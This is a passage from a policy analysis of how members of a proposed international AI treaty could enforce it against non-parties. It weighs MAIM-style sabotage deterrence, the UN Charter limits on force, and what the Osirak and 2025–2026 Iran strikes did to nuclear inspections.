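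As a last resort, members can take what the annotated draft calls "protective actions", which include cyber operations, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. These actions must be necessary and proportionate, and members should normally try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council first. Members can skip those steps in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", which could describe almost any training run already under way.

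The draft's standard of proof is "credible evidence", which it does not define. A single member could decide that the evidence met this standard and attack without a vote. The treaty's Executive Council would review the action afterwards. The attacker would have to publish its purpose, its targets and its conditions for stopping, but not its evidence. The draft also presumes that any unauthorised training above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. Dozens of models had passed the 10^24 limit by mid-2025, so this presumption could apply to a country training a fairly ordinary model.

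That standard is too weak for military action. The draft also doesn't ensure that members will gather evidence, because it encourages them to help detect dangerous work in non-parties but does not require them to.

### Whether partial membership is enough

MIRI says that partial membership "is not a deal-breaker", but that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips must join.

The claim is most convincing for a rich country that imports its chips. If the United States, China and their suppliers were members, they could cut off new hardware without proving anything about the country's intentions. MIRI notes that most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with one or both powers, so sanctions would hurt. The main weakness of these measures is that the country would keep the hardware it already owns. A Gulf state with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^27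 FLOP in under ten months, probably before sanctions led it to stop.

For a small state that hosts foreign firms or researchers, the rules on assistance matter more than the trade restrictions. Members could order their own companies to leave and prosecute citizens who stayed. The host government might be glad to end an unwanted project in return for access to supervised computing. These measures would do little about a small team improving a downloaded model, because members would probably never learn that the team existed.

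Partial membership is not enough if the United States or China stays out. China makes its own chips, and the United States designs most of the chips used elsewhere. Both have nuclear weapons, so members could not realistically threaten to bomb their data centres. Sanctions on either would also cost the members a great deal.

MIRI also warns that members with their own hardware might abandon the treaty if they doubted that anyone could stop an outsider's project. Suspicion alone could lead them to leave, so a false alarm that nobody could disprove might damage the treaty as much as a real programme would.

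A member that left would have to give 12 months' notice and, under inspection, hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. Members could still take protective actions against it afterwards. A government leaving to build a forbidden model would have little reason to cooperate with these exit requirements.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

States could also threaten one another's AI projects without any treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals would respond to any state's bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage would begin covertly and could escalate to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. The paper also suggests building data centres in remote areas,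 where an attack would kill fewer civilians.

MAIM's clearest red line is a large number of AI systems doing AI research without people, each generation designing the next. To enforce it, rivals have to detect when a state crosses it. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so they don't have to rely on spies alone.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't see, and to see it, the state would first need the inspections. The essay adds that sabotage would usually only delay a project, because developers can return to a copy of the model saved before the damage. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. MIRI would put the red line earlier, at chip factories or large concentrations of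 hardware, which are easier to monitor.

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes two ways observation could fail. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence, or they might miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, although the company had not been hiding its work as a secret programme would. Spying could itself cause a crisis, because a state can use the same access to monitor a rival's project or to steal from it.

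Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND object that a state loses about as much by giving up a project as by having it sabotaged. If so, getting caught adds almost no penalty, and under Parshall's model of deterrence only near-certain discovery would stop a government.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving rivals time to act. They also think red lines can work without being exact, just as American generals don't specify how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response. A state that protected its project against sabotage would have to divert resources from research and would show others that it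 meant to continue.

Rivals may sabotage one another whether or not anyone recommends it, but they would still need evidence of what the other side is doing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that a standoff based on the threat of sabotage is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and is able to sabotage it. The United States and China might meet both conditions, but the members of a treaty made up mostly of middle powers would probably meet neither against them.

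### When members could legally use force

Refusing to trade with a non-party is usually lawful, although trade agreements may limit it. But Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another, so even a public threat to bomb a data centre could be illegal. The Charter's two main exceptions are force authorised by the Security Council and self-defence, which Article 51 preserves "if an armed attack occurs".

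Many governments and lawyers accept that a state may strike first if an attack is imminent, but far fewer accept the use of force against a danger that might develop later. In 2004, a high-level UN panel concluded that a state with good evidence of such a danger should take the matter to the Security Council.

Training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. The annotated draft nevertheless claims that self-defence may require pre-emptive action against superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that seeking total dominance through AI could count as an act of war, and they expect international norms to change as governments understand the stakes. Norms may change in this way, but members that acted today would be relying on a disputed reading of the law.

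The members could promise in their treaty not to treat one another's protective actions as aggression, but that would not remove a non-party's rights under the UN Charter, which takes priority over conflicting agreements under Article 103. The law on cyber operations is less settled. An operation that destroyed hardware would probably count as force, but governments disagree about how to classify one that only spoiled a training run.

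The Security Council might authorise action against a Gulf importer, but not against the United States or China, which hold vetoes. Members that went to the Council would have to show some of their evidence, which could expose their sources.

### What the strikes on Iraq and Iran did to knowledge

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Iraq was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the reactor was subject to IAEA inspection. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

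After Israel destroyed a known Iraqi reactor, inspectors kept their access to Iraq's declared nuclear material. They checked it throughout the 1980s and reported nothing missing, while Iraq secretly worked on uranium enrichment, partly in other buildings at the same site. Foreign governments did not discover the scale of the enrichment programme until 1991. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concludes that the strike prompted a determined weapons programme that had not existed before, but also pushed Iraq towards a slower technical route. Other scholars think Iraq had wanted a bomb all along.

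The strikes on Iran damaged more hardware and left inspectors knowing less. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement and said that the agency could not rule out diversion of nuclear material. The board did not find that Iran was building a bomb, and American intelligence agencies had judged in March that it was not. Israel attacked on 13 June, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June.

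The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month. Iran suspended cooperation by law on 2 July. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that on the first day of the attacks, Iran announced it would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and material. Inspectors therefore could not assume the uranium was still where they had last seen it.

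Before the strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, and had verified all but 8 kg of it. If enriched further, this stock would be enough for ten weapons by the agency's standard. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reports that the agency and Western governments believe most of it survived. By June 2026, the agency could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

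Inspectors also lost track of an enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. The IAEA had planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

In September 2025, Iran and the IAEA agreed on procedures for resuming inspections, and by November inspectors had visited many undamaged sites. Iran ended that agreement on 20 November, the day the agency's board passed another resolution demanding information. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and inspections stopped once more. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors visited only the Bushehr power station in the quarter before the board's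 November 2026 meeting.

The strikes achieved much of their physical purpose by destroying or badly damaging the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran had also contributed to the loss of knowledge by keeping inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops since 2021 and removing much of their monitoring equipment in 2022. Najafi (2025), in *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*, blamed the attacks for the state of inspections. The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that no technical obstacle now prevents inspectors from returning. The attacks interrupted the inspections, and Iran's decisions have since prolonged the interruption.

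A state outside the treaty would have no treaty inspectors to expel, so members would lose less access by attacking it, but they could lose track of its chips. The 40,000 H100s in a large data centre make up about 5,000 standard servers, which would fit in a few dozen lorries. If the owner expected an attack, it could spread them among buildings too small for satellites to find. Dispersed chips would be less useful than dispersed uranium, because they still need electricity and cooling. A copy of the finished model would be much easier to keep safe.

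### Whether pressure drives programmes into hiding

Iraq turned to secret enrichment after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor, and India learned to hide its test preparations after American diplomats showed it a satellite photograph. A non-party that feared sabotage would have similar reasons to disconnect its data centres, restrict its staff and build underground. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threats of missile strikes and would be dangerously unstable.

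The reply is that determined governments hide their programmes anyway. Iran began building its underground enrichment plant at Fordow almost two decades before the 2025 strikes. Hiding also slows a programme. A state that replaced an open site of 40,000 H100s with a concealed one of 10,000 would need eight years for a training run that had taken two, unless its methods improved. Hendrycks and Khoja add that frontier data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily.

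This reply is convincing for the largest training runs, but less so for research and post-training, which need far fewer chips. It also assumes that members can offer only threats. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr prefers mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience, which they would build by making the AI ecosystem harder to disrupt. Such resilience could calm a rivalry between great powers, but it would also make a non-party's programme harder for treaty members to sabotage.

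Reassurance would matter particularly to a government deciding whether to join. Iraq and Iran both belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had admitted inspectors before foreign aircraft bombed their nuclear sites. A state considering an AI treaty could reasonably fear that attackers would use a list of its data centres to choose targets. Members could promise not to attack any site that was open to inspection and within the treaty's limits, and extend the promise to non-parties that admitted inspectors. The annotated draft contains no such promise. Members would give up little by making it, since they could inspect the sites it covered, and it would give a hesitant state a reason to show them more.
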